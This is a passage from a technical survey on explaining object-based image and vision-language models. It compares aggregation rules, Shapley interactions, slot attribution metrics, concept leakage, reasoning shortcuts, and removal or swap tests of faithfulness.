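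Concatenation, which keeps track of which object each word came from, scored within a point of the better of sum and max on VOC and COCO, and scored highest on SUN397. On COCOLogic it scored about three points below them. The researchers suggest that this lower score may be acceptable when people need to know which object a word came from. But the contributions under sum can also be traced exactly, so the stronger reason to choose concatenation would be a task where the boxes have a meaningful order.

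The number of boxes mattered about as much as the rule. The table shows accuracy on COCOLogic.

| Rule | 1 box (%) | 3 boxes (%) | 5 boxes (%) | 7 boxes (%) | 10 boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 67.8 | 68.8 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Max | 64.3 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| Concatenation | 65.3 | 66.3 | 63.1 | 62.2 | 60.2 |
| Sum with count | 67.4 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 61.4 |

OCB's main result on COCOLogic, 68.8% for sum with three boxes, is also the highest of the 30 reported combinations of rule and box limit, so it may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. On COCO, by contrast, accuracy under max kept rising, from 60.9% with one box to 64.1% with ten.

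One likely reason for the difference is that COCO's labels record only what is present, while several of COCOLogic's rules also require something to be absent. A single box wrongly given a score for "person" can make an empty chair count as occupied. If each box has a 3% chance of this mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 9% with three boxes and 26% with ten.

### What a linear layer cannot express

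COCOLogic-V2 includes the exclusive-or rule "either a dog or a car, but not both". A linear layer can't represent this rule, even with better object detection, for the same reason it couldn't represent the rule about bottles, cups and pizzas. Adding a car should raise the score when there is no dog and lower it when there is one.

This failure barely lowers ordinary accuracy. For the rule, Steinmann and colleagues list 674 test images with a dog or a car alone and only 19 with both. A model that had learned plain "or" would classify about 97% of these images correctly.

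Exclusive-or becomes possible when the other cases have classes of their own and the highest score wins. Let d and c be 1 when a dog or a car is present and 0 otherwise, and let n = d + c be the number of kinds present. Three linear scores are then enough:

| n | "Neither": 0 | "Exactly one": n − 0.5 | "Both": 2n − 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | Neither |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Exactly one |
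| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | Both |

The score for "exactly one" keeps rising when the second kind appears, but the score for "both" overtakes it. The first version of COCOLogic allowed something similar because its ten classes competed. A photograph with a dog, a car and nothing else from the rules breaks "Leash vs Licence" but belongs to "Odd Ride Out", so the model could learn to score "Odd Ride Out" higher. COCOLogic-V2 gives each rule its own yes/no output, so a model can no longer rely on one class outscoring another. Competition between classes also complicates the explanation, because a reader who sees only the score for "exactly one" would think a second animal or vehicle made that answer more likely.

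Exact numbers cause the same difficulty. A score that rises or falls steadily with the number of cups can't be high at three and low at both two and four. Detection errors make counting harder still. Steinmann and colleagues found that OCB and the detector-based models did little better than the others on the rules that involve counting, although OCB and the detector-based models had access to the number of objects.

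A linear layer can express absence by giving "person" a negative weight, but if the model misses a person, the answer can be wrong with nothing in the explanation to show it. In practice, absence was one of the easier problems. Of the ten rules, models handled near misses best on "a couch or chair, and no person", where finding the person is usually enough to answer correctly.

OCB also cannot represent "next to", because the final layer never receives the boxes' positions. COCOLogic-V2 does not test for this gap, since its rules depend only on which objects are present and how many there are.

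### Adding products and curves

One remedy is to multiply scores within each object before adding up the objects:

red-ball score = Σⱼ redⱼ × ballⱼ

Multiplying each object's scores before summing gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the photograph of the red ball and 0 for the photograph of the red dog. Each object still makes its own contribution to the sum, so the explanation remains traceable. Multiplying the totals after summing gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both photographs, because the sum discards which scores belonged to the same object. Products of the image-level indicators also solve exclusive-or, since d + c − 2dc is 1 when exactly one of d and c is 1, and 0 otherwise.

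The drawback is the number of possible terms. A vocabulary of 15,000 words has about 112 million pairs, which is too many weights for anyone to read. Relations would also require terms for pairs of objects, and seven boxes have 42 ordered pairs.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, provide a theory that includes such terms. They write the score for a class as a sum of functions, each of which depends on one concept or a small group of concepts:

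f(z) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(zⱼ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) + …

In this formula, called the Hoeffding decomposition, the first sum contains the main effects and the second contains the interactions between pairs. Each function must average to zero when any smaller group of its own concepts is held fixed, so a function for a pair can contain only effects that the single-concept functions don't include. Under mild conditions, this makes the decomposition unique. Bénard and colleagues first train XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and then decompose the trained model.

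Bénard and colleagues used only the main effects in their experiments, because they wanted each class to depend on very few concepts. Each concept gets a curve instead of a straight line, and the curve is often flat at both ends with a sharp rise between. This improves accuracy when few concepts are allowed, though not on every dataset. With an average of five concepts per class, accuracy rose from 41% to 61% on ImageNet but fell from 44% to 40% on 200 species of bird. The curves also reduced leakage between concepts. When the researchers added irrelevant concepts whose scores partly copied the real ones, these made up 72% of the concepts the linear model selected on ImageNet, but only 4% of those their model selected.

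Curves alone still can't express exclusive-or, because the effect of a dog would have to depend on whether there is a car. Bénard and colleagues suggest adding a new concept for an important interaction, which has the same drawback as adding "red ball next to a dog" to a whole-image list. Their model also doesn't combine several objects. In its test on aerial photographs, it explains one detected object at a time, using a crop of the object and a second crop, ten times as wide and high, that includes its surroundings.

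### Giving each part its own words

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) avoids some of the binding problem by making each concept specific to one kind of object. Its model estimates a sheep's pain from its face. A detector finds the eyes, ears and nose, and the model scores each region for states that only that part can have, such as "ear rotated" or "eye partly closed". The model keeps the highest score for each state from any suitable region, and a linear layer predicts one of three pain levels from the eight resulting scores.

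"Rotated" can't be attributed to the nose when it describes an ear, so taking the maximum loses less information here than in the red ball example. The maximum also suits the task, because averaging would let a normal ear dilute the evidence from an affected one. You can't tell from the combined score which ear was rotated, but the program can look that up. This approach works because sheep have the same few parts in every photograph. A similar model for everyday scenes would need a separate "red" for balls, dogs, coats and every other kind of object.

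The readable concept model was somewhat less accurate than an opaque model that averaged the regions' features. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán measured agreement with the correct pain level using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The concept model scored 0.52 and the opaque model scored 0.61. With 484 images, only 24 of them showing severe pain, the results varied a lot between test groups.

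Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also let the regions exchange information before the model scored them. One round of exchange raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.52 but lowered the accuracy of the concept scores from 91% to 80%. They explain that an eye's score then partly describes the rest of the face, which breaks the condition that each encoding should describe only its own object. This is plausible but doesn't explain all the results, since three rounds of exchange brought concept accuracy back to 91%. Concept accuracy is also not a very sensitive measure, since always naming the most common state would score 87%.

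### Letting the model weight the objects

Attention takes a weighted average of the objects' encodings instead of treating them equally:

z = Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ,  where Σⱼ aⱼ = 1

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) proposed this for problems where a set of items, such as the regions of an image, has a label but the individual items do not. A small network calculates the weights aⱼ from the encodings hⱼ. The paper suggests reading a high weight as a sign that the item was responsible for a positive label.

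An object's weight shows how much it entered the average, but not how it affected the answer. An object with a large weight could count strongly for one class and against another. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) makes this point about moments in a recording and recommends predicting every class for each moment before multiplying by the weights. The same method applies to objects. If the classifier is linear, object j, with weight aⱼ and features hⱼ, contributes aⱼ(w · hⱼ) to the score of a class with coefficients w. These contributions can be positive or negative, and they add up to the class's score, apart from a constant.

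However, the network that chooses the weights remains opaque, and each object's weight depends on the others. An average also loses the number of objects, since two identical dogs with weights of 0.5 each produce the same vector as one dog with a weight of 1. The Set Transformer used on CLEVR-Hans is even harder to trace because it mixes the objects' rows before combining them.

### Writing a rule about the objects

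Programs avoid the aggregation problem by leaving the objects as separate rows. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Pix2Code*, describe each object by the coordinates of its box and by properties such as shape, size and colour. From a few positive and negative images, their system searches for a program that separates the two groups. A program for the red ball could be

there exists an object u such that colour(u) = red and shape(u) = ball

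The variable u links the properties because both tests must succeed for the same object. Other building blocks include "for all" and "count", and the coordinates make it possible to define relations. During training, the system adds frequently used program pieces to its library, and a network learns which pieces to try first.

A correct program stays accurate however many objects a scene contains. Wüst and colleagues tested the rule "all objects are cubes" with accurate object descriptions. The program was right every time on scenes with 5, 8 and 10 objects, while a neural network's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. For "all objects are metal and one is grey", one of three runs found a program that fitted the examples but did not capture the rule, so average accuracy with ten objects was 89%.

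Programs also have drawbacks. The search solved only about 81% of the tasks on the two synthetic benchmarks. On tasks that required counting, Pix2Code scored 56%, compared with 62% for the neural network. Adding hand-written counting functions raised its accuracy to nearly 90%. On COCO photographs, it reached 93% for "a dog and a person" but 68% for "three people". A program also treats every detected property as certain, so one missed person changes the count.

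The later vision-language programs of Wüst and colleagues come from a search that runs for at most ten seconds, considers only programs up to a certain depth, and returns the most accurate one it finds. These limits may exclude longer rules. In the small version of COCOLogic-V2, Steinmann and colleagues found that the search struggled with the rule "exactly one kind of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus" even when given the true objects.

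Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, express relations without a program. A vision-language model receives the image and the question and writes up to five statements, such as (pancake, is on, plate), each with an importance score from 0 to 1. It then answers without the image. For each possible next word y of the answer, the method combines the probabilities based on the separate statements:

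log p(y) = Σₖ s̄ₖ log pₖ(y) + constant

Here s̄ₖ is the importance of statement k after a softmax, so each statement's contribution can be traced. But the importance scores have less influence than they appear to, because the softmax flattens them. If one of five statements has a score of 1 and the others have 0, the statement with a score of 1 gets 40% of the total weight and each of the others still gets 15%.

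The answers depend on the statements. When Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the statements with unrelated ones, accuracy on GQA questions with Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 55% to 12%. The same model scored 61% when it answered directly from the image. The method is relevant to relations but only loosely to objects, because it has no boxes or masks. If a photograph contains two red balls, "the red ball is next to the dog" doesn't identify which ball is next to the dog. The model also sees the question while it writes the statements, so it may do most of the reasoning then, before the part that can be traced.

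### Sharing credit among objects

If the last step has to remain a neural network, Shapley values can divide its output among the objects. The idea comes from game theory, where it shares a team's reward among the players. Let N be the set of n objects and v(S) the model's output when only the objects in S are available. The Shapley value of object i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

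Object i's value is the average change in the output when that object is added, taken over every possible order of adding the objects. These values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the output with all the objects and the output with none.

As with integrated gradients, a value for each object doesn't show how the objects work together. The interaction between two objects measures this:

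Δ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The table shows four models whose answer depends on a dog and a ball, for a photograph that contains both.

| The output is | Dog's value | Ball's value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both are present | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 if at least one is present | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| ½ for each one present | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 1 if exactly one is present | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The first three models have the same Shapley values but different interactions. Judging by the values in the last row, neither object matters, yet removing either one would change the answer. With more than two objects, the method averages the interaction over the possible sets of other objects. *MultiSHAP* (2025) uses such interactions between image patches and the words in a question, and interprets negative ones as conflict or redundancy.

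*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) gives a practical reason to include interactions. Background patches may contribute little alone but help a detector when the object is visible, so a ranking by individual values can overlook them. The *shapiq* software (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) calculates interactions for groups of any size.

The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Three objects have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million, and each subset requires another run of the model. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) saves time by first hiding one object at a time and then sampling some of the combinations. It reports a 92% correlation between the first step alone and the exact values. But hiding one object at a time fails when either of two objects is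 enough to support the answer, because the answer stays the same when either one is hidden and both seem irrelevant.

None of this is necessary for a linear layer applied to a sum. If S determines which lists enter the sum, each object's Shapley value is w · cⱼ and all interactions are zero. For max, Shapley values divide the credit more fairly than giving it all to the list with the highest score. In the worked example, the "dog" score of 0.6 splits into 0.45 for the dog's box and 0.15 for the whole image. These figures describe only the last step. Hiding the dog in the photograph would also change the whole-image list.

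### From one image to the whole model

An explanation for a single image identifies the objects that led to the answer, such as a particular dog and ball. Someone deciding whether to use the model also needs to know how it behaves in general. When a model sums the object representations and applies a linear layer, the weights show this, because an extra 0.1 for "person" changes the score for a class by the same amount in every photograph. When it concatenates them instead, the weights are less informative, because a weight for "red in the second box" reflects the detector's ordering as much as the scene.

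Weights can also be ambiguous, because different weights can produce the same predictions. In the sheep model, the scores for the states of one part add up to 1. If an eye is open with score p and partly closed with score 1 − p, weights of 2 and 1 give 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1. Weights of 1 and 0 with an extra constant of 1 give the same total, but only the first pair makes a partly closed eye look like positive evidence. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore subtract the average weight within each part and interpret only the differences.

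Bénard and colleagues use the curves to describe the model as a whole. To explain a single image, they look for a prime implicant, a minimal set of concepts whose scores guarantee the answer whatever the other scores are. For one aerial photograph of a highway, seven concepts affected the highway score, but four were enough to guarantee the answer. Such a set is more informative than a list cut off at an arbitrary length, and the same test could be applied to objects.

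A program can combine evidence from many objects while keeping track of each one. The rule "there exists a red ball" can be applied to every image, and when the answer is yes, the object that satisfies the rule explains why. A negative answer can't be traced to one object, because it depends on every object failing the test. A rule can also be wrong in a way that the examples don't reveal. For a task about three blue objects, Pix2Code found the rule "more than two blue objects", which fitted all the images because none of the negative ones contained only three blue objects.

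Averaging many single-image explanations can misrepresent the rule a model follows. Suppose a model accepts images with a dog or a car but not both, and most photographs contain at most one of them. In those photographs, the explanations attribute a yes entirely to whichever object is present. The average would suggest that the model accepts any image with a dog or a car, and the few photographs with both would barely change it.

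The near misses in COCOLogic-V2 let a tester check a general statement directly. For this rule, Steinmann and colleagues label photographs with only a dog, only a car, both and neither, so the tester can measure how often the model answers yes in each group. If it usually answers yes to the first three groups and no to the last, it has learned "or", even if its weights or averages seem to show otherwise. This test shows how the model behaves on the named objects, but it can't rule out other shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises "as many people as surfboards" partly from the water.

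## Do object-level explanations report what the model used?

Near misses can show which rule a model follows, but not which of its object vectors led to a particular answer. A model could follow the right rule about dogs and balls while getting its evidence for the ball from the slot that covers the dog. An explanation that pointed to the ball's slot would be false, even though the answer, the rule and the outline of the ball were all correct. Surveys like OCEAN's can't detect this kind of error.

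### Slots inside a vision-language model

Singh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on photographs. They built vision-language models in which a slot model replaces the usual image encoder. A small network called the connector converts each slot into a vector that the language model can process like a word. They first trained the connector alone on 558,000 examples, then trained it together with the language model on another 665,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. They can test the finished model on many sets of questions without retraining it.

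One comparison model receives DINOv2's patch vectors instead of slots, and a "blind" model receives random noise, so its only useful input is the question. The best slot model overall was Singh and colleagues' own, mFRESA, which learns to reconstruct an image's pixels, its DINOv2 features and a description of its edges. The table shows accuracy with Qwen2-7B as the language model.

| Test | Blind (%) | mFRESA, 7 slots (%) | DINOv2, 196 patches (%) |
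|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions | 45.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| GQA, questions with several steps | 40.3 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| OOD-CV, unusual textures and backgrounds | 51.0 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| SugarCrepe, choosing between similar captions | 53.3 | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| NaturalBench, answers that change with the image | 0.5 | 6.8 | 9.9 |

On VQAv2, the slot model scored 7% lower than the patch model. On NaturalBench it scored 31% lower, and 50% lower with a smaller language model, Phi-2. NaturalBench requires a model to recognise objects, match attributes to them and understand their relations, the abilities slots should help with most. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues had found seven slots about as good as patches on photographs, but they used much smaller question-answering networks, and a large language model can apparently extract more from the patches.

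### Better masks did not mean better answers

Singh and colleagues compared four slot models that start from DINOv2. FT-DINOSAUR had the most accurate masks, with an average overlap of 34.5% on COCO, but the lowest VQAv2 accuracy (61.0% with Phi-2). DINOSAURv2 had an overlap of 27.3% and an accuracy of 63.8%. Across the four models, the rank correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.2.

That figure depends entirely on FT-DINOSAUR, since the other three models rank in the same order on both measures. Singh and colleagues suggest that FT-DINOSAUR's features became less general when its developers fine-tuned the encoder on a fairly small set of photographs. A larger comparison tested eight models on GQA questions. Its published scores give a rank correlation of about −0.3 between mask quality and answer accuracy with either language model, although the paper itself reports weak positive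 values of 0.35 and 0.50. Either way, mask quality does not reliably predict how well a model will answer.

Working with synthetic scenes, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues had found a much closer connection in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2022). They trained four object-centric designs on five sets of scenes, with ten runs of each, and then trained small networks to predict each object's properties from its vector. Predictions were better for models with a higher ARI, on all five sets and for every property.

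The two results probably differ because the models' features came from different sources. Dittadi and colleagues trained whole models from scratch, so a model that failed to separate two objects usually described both badly. Singh and colleagues' models start from pretrained features that already contain much of the information needed to answer the questions, and even a rough mask can capture it. The tasks also differ in that a language model can combine evidence from all seven slots, whereas Dittadi and colleagues' small networks had to describe each object from one vector.

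### Grounded accuracy

Accuracy and mask quality don't show whether a model answered from the slots that cover the relevant objects. To measure this, Singh and colleagues took 10,000 GQA questions that come with boxes around the objects they refer to, and used a segmentation model to turn the boxes into outlines. They first calculated grounded accuracy, an existing measure that multiplies each correct answer by the overlap between the model's masks and the relevant objects:

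G-Acc = (1/N) Σₙ correctₙ × overlap(predicted masks, relevant objects)

Here N is the number of questions, and correctₙ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their own measure, attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA), uses only the masks of the slots that most influenced the answer:

AwGA = (1/N) Σₙ correctₙ × overlap(masks of the K most influential slots, relevant objects)

K is the number of relevant objects in the question. A slot's influence is its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the slot.

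Suppose the question is "Is there a red ball next to a dog?", so K is 2. The dog takes up 40 patches and the ball takes up 10. One slot covers the dog and 5 patches of lawn, another covers exactly the ball, and a third covers 100 other patches of lawn. The table shows how three models would score on this question.

| Answer | Most influential slots | Shared patches | Combined patches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
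| Right | Dog and ball | 50 | 55 | 0.91 |
| Right | Dog and lawn | 40 | 155 | 0.26 |
| Wrong | Dog and ball | 50 | 55 | 0 |

If these were instead one model's results on three such questions, its accuracy would be 67% and its AwGA would be 39%.

The actual scores with Qwen2-7B were much lower.

| Slot model | Accuracy (%) | G-Acc (%) | AwGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mFRESA | 71.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 65.2 | 36.3 | 15.4 |
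| SPOT | 68.3 | 41.5 | 15.1 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 68.5 | 33.2 | 12.4 |

mFRESA's AwGA of 15.9% is an average overlap, not the share of questions it answered from the right slots. Dividing by accuracy (71.4%) gives the average overlap for correct answers alone, which is 58% for the predicted masks and 22% for the most influential slots. Imperfect masks account for more than half of the drop from 71.4 to 15.9, and the other 25 points depend on which slots the gradients select.

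### Why is the score so low?

The models may really be using the wrong slots. Singh and colleagues show a photograph for which SPOT and StableLSD both answered correctly, even though neither model's most influential slots covered the relevant object. This could happen because self-attention has spread information about the object to other patches. Some correct answers may also depend little on any slot, since the blind model answered 40% of GQA questions correctly. The GQA outlines include only the objects that a question refers to, so a slot with useful evidence from elsewhere in the scene counts as wrong.

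Splitting an object over several slots would also lower the score. If a dog is split equally over three slots and K is 1, the overlap can't exceed one third, even if the model used all three. AwGA is designed to penalise this, because an explanation showing only one of the slots would leave out most of the evidence.

Gradients may also be a bad measure of what the model used. Suppose the output is min(1, 2s), where s is the strength of the evidence in a slot. When s is 0.9, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, because a small change in s doesn't affect the output. But removing the evidence would lower the output to 0. Integrated gradients would correctly give the slot an importance of 1.

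But when Singh and colleagues used integrated gradients instead, the scores fell further. With Phi-2, mFRESA's AwGA dropped from 13.9% to 9.5%. The two methods ranked six slot models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.77, so AwGA may be useful for comparing models even if the scores themselves are unreliable.

Integrated gradients can also overlook important evidence. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked LLaVA-7B, a patch-based model, to list the objects in photographs. It named the target object 58.1% of the time. When they replaced the patch vectors covering that object, about 8% of the total, the figure fell to 19.4%. When they instead used integrated gradients to choose the same number of patches to replace, it fell only to 44.0%. Replacing random patches lowered it to 56.6%. One likely reason is that patches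 of the same object contain overlapping information, so no single patch seems essential. The same problem would arise with two slots that share an object.

A baseline with randomly chosen slots would make AwGA easier to interpret. For a question about one object, a random choice among seven slots would find the right one one time in seven. If that slot overlapped the object by 58% and the others not at all, the average overlap would be about 8%. Under integrated gradients, the overlap for mFRESA's correct answers was about 14%, not far above this estimated baseline.

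AwGA shows that explaining these models' answers by displaying the slots with the largest gradients would often highlight the wrong part of the photograph. It doesn't establish that the models usually answer from the wrong objects.

### Leakage

Even if an explanation identifies the right slot, it may describe the slot's contents incorrectly. Suppose a model gives a ball a "red" score of 0.90 when the photograph has no dog and 0.92 when it has one. A person would read both scores as "red", but if the final layer gives this score a weight of 100, the difference adds 2 points to the answer. Because the "red" score also carries information about the dog, which is called leakage, the explanation would wrongly credit those points to the ball's colour.

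*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies celebrities as male or female. The model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team that appears in the photograph.

To measure leakage, researchers sort the concepts by how closely their true values are related to the label, starting with the least related. They train two linear classifiers, one on the concepts' true values and the other on the model's scores, using the first concept, then the first two, and so on. Unrelated concepts should barely predict the label, so if the model's scores for them predict it better than the true values do, the scores must contain other information about the label. The leakage measure averages this advantage over all the steps and rescales it to a maximum of 1.

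The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model, trained on true concept labels, with two that rely on other models. LaBo uses CLIP's similarity scores directly, and VLG-CBM learns from labels produced by Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts. F1 measures label accuracy, and a higher DCI again means a closer match between the scores and the true properties. All three measures have a maximum of 1.

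| Images and model | Label F1 | DCI | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes, standard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Rendered shapes, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Rendered shapes, VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Celebrity faces, standard | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Celebrity faces, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Celebrity faces, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

On faces, all three models predicted the label well, but VLG-CBM's scores were a poor match for the concepts they were named after and had heavy leakage. On photographs of birds, VLG-CBM had almost no leakage, so leakage depends on the task as well as the method.

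LaBo's results show that leakage can occur even when word scores aren't trained on the labels. This matters most for OCB, which also takes its word scores from CLIP without such training. OCB's separate crops limit how much a ball's scores can reveal about a dog, but a score called "red" could still carry information about the ball's texture or the grass in the box.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A concept can also have the wrong meaning even when every answer is right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network detects the two concepts, and a fixed rule combines them. Training checks only whether the car stops when it should, so the network could learn to report "red light" for pedestrians as well as red lights.

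| Scene | Concepts reported | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop |

Every decision is correct, but the explanation for the third one is false. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The shortcut becomes dangerous if a new rule allows the car to pass a red light in an emergency when there are no pedestrians. The network never reports a pedestrian, so the car would drive on even if one were there.

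Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of such shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They showed that a model can reach the optimum of its training objective with the wrong concepts, so better optimisation won't correct them. Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rule, the range of training examples, the networks the model can learn and the objective. Training on labels for the concepts is a direct remedy, but those labels are often unavailable.

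Most concept bottleneck models also have to learn the rule that maps concepts to an answer, which leaves more ways to reach the right answer with the wrong concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which training recovers both the intended concepts and the intended rule. In the paper's experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

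Separating objects would prevent some shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues mention a model that adds two digits and uses the concepts meant for the left digit to describe the right one. A network that encoded each digit separately couldn't make this swap. A model that separates objects could still label a pedestrian "red light", but the mistake would be easier to notice because the explanation would show a picture of the pedestrian next to that label.

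### Audits of concept bottleneck models

CUB, the set of photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used, is the standard test for concept bottleneck models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how well the concepts alone can identify a species by training classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of concept bottleneck models is typically above 70%.

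The annotations are noisy, with only one annotator per photograph, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit. The models also learn from different labels, because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concepts, even when some weren't visible. These labels agree with the individual annotations only 82% of the time. A model can therefore get a perfect concept score by recognising the species first and then reporting its typical features.

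Most of the additional accuracy came from letting each concept score depend on more of the image. When the scores could draw on the whole bird, a linear classifier identified the species from the scores with 72% accuracy. When each score came from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, this fell to 43%. Training the concepts and the species together raised species accuracy to 55%, but the accuracy of the concept scores fell from 90% to 71%.

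Even with small patches, the evidence often came from the wrong place. When the model was trained on the shared species labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The model was using the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail. Training on the individual annotations raised the figure for the body to 46%.

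Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. One model they tested was a concept embedding model, which shows a score for each concept and predicts the species from a vector for each concept. Its scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice the drop from blurring a random part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and a user watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

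In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied bottlenecks added to an already trained network. They call a bottleneck faithful if its scores match the true concepts in the images it will be used on, which is different from showing what the model used. Like Tapli and colleagues, they found that meaningless concepts can give competitive accuracy.

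They tested whether the concepts mean what their names suggest by replacing the trained final step with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. Each image showed a single shape with a colour and a texture, and belonged to one of 36 classes.

| Labels used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy (%) | Trained final step (%) | Correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
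| True labels, very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained final step hid all the failures because it could learn to use any information in the scores. Random label errors did little harm because they averaged out during training, but consistent errors did not average out, as would happen if a labelling model reported a boat whenever it detected water. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts in these artificial images, but Debole and colleagues found that 97% of the concepts it reported on CUB photographs were correct, so the 4% result shouldn't be taken as a measure of its performance in general.

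Several of these findings also apply to object-level concepts. Slots built from DINOv2's features have the same wide view that helped the bird models, while separate crops mostly remove it. If dogs and balls usually appear together and training uses labels for the whole image, a dog's slot could learn to score highly for "ball", much as the head stood in for the wings. The 37.5% figure reflects CUB's annotations and is weak evidence about other tasks.

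A researcher can apply the replacement test directly to a table of objects by replacing the final layer with a hand-written program and checking whether accuracy drops. Yi and colleagues' system on CLEVR already uses such a program, so its almost perfect accuracy is good evidence that the table's columns encode the properties they are labeled with.

### Removing or swapping an object

A more direct test of an explanation is to change one object's encoding and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. It has four steps:

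1. Record how much the explanation credits each object.
2. Predict how the score will change without that object.
3. Remove the object's encoding, leave the others alone and run the rest of the model.
4. Compare the predicted and actual changes, including for objects that supposedly don't matter.

The table shows possible results for the photograph of a dog, a red ball and a blue ball.

| Object removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
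|---|---|---|
| Dog | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| Red ball | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Blue ball | 0 | −0.9 |

The explanation is nearly right about the dog. The small change for the red ball suggests that other slots contain the same evidence. The blue ball mattered, although the explanation listed it as unused. The average error is 0.63 points.

Swapping encodings can test a claim about a single property, such as the ball's colour, much as repainting the ball in the photograph would. Swapping in the encoding of another red ball is a useful control because the answer should stay the same.

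If a linear layer takes a sum of object encodings as input, removing an encoding always changes the output by the predicted amount, so this test provides no new information. An informative test is to remove the object from the photograph and encode the edited photograph. If deleting the ball changes the dog's encoding, that encoding also depended on the ball, which violates the second condition for faithfulness.

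Dittadi and colleagues ran a related test in synthetic scenes. They changed the colour, shape or texture of one object and found that predictions about the other objects stayed about as accurate as before. This is encouraging for slots, but a slot could still contain information about a neighbouring object that doesn't affect those predictions.

*Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a direct removal test on a model that has eight object slots and predicts the outcomes of physical events in videos. Hiding the slot for the object in question lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 63.3%, while hiding an irrelevant slot lowered it only to 70.9%. The prediction evidently depended more on the relevant slot. But the researchers chose which slots to hide by their role in the event, not from an explanation, and did not predict the size of the change. The model also has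 routes from the video features that bypass the object slots, so a list of slots would be an incomplete explanation. The preprint contains unfilled placeholders, so its figures deserve some caution.

*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) comes closest to a swap test whose result is predicted in advance. It used a small transformer that fills in missing pieces of simple boards containing objects. The researchers swapped the parts of its internal vectors that they believed represented objects A and B, then checked whether the network filled in the piece belonging to the other object. The boards are far simpler than photographs, and the researchers had to locate the object representations themselves.

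Removal tests are more common in vision-language models that use patches. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that replacing an object's patch vectors made models much worse at identifying the object. *CircuitProbe* (2025) extended the method to video. Replacing 573 vectors that covered the relevant objects reduced accuracy on open-ended questions by 92.6%, while replacing 900 random ones reduced it by 10.7%. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) applied the method to spatial relations. It replaced the vectors of either of the two objects in a question and, as a control, replaced an equal number of random vectors.

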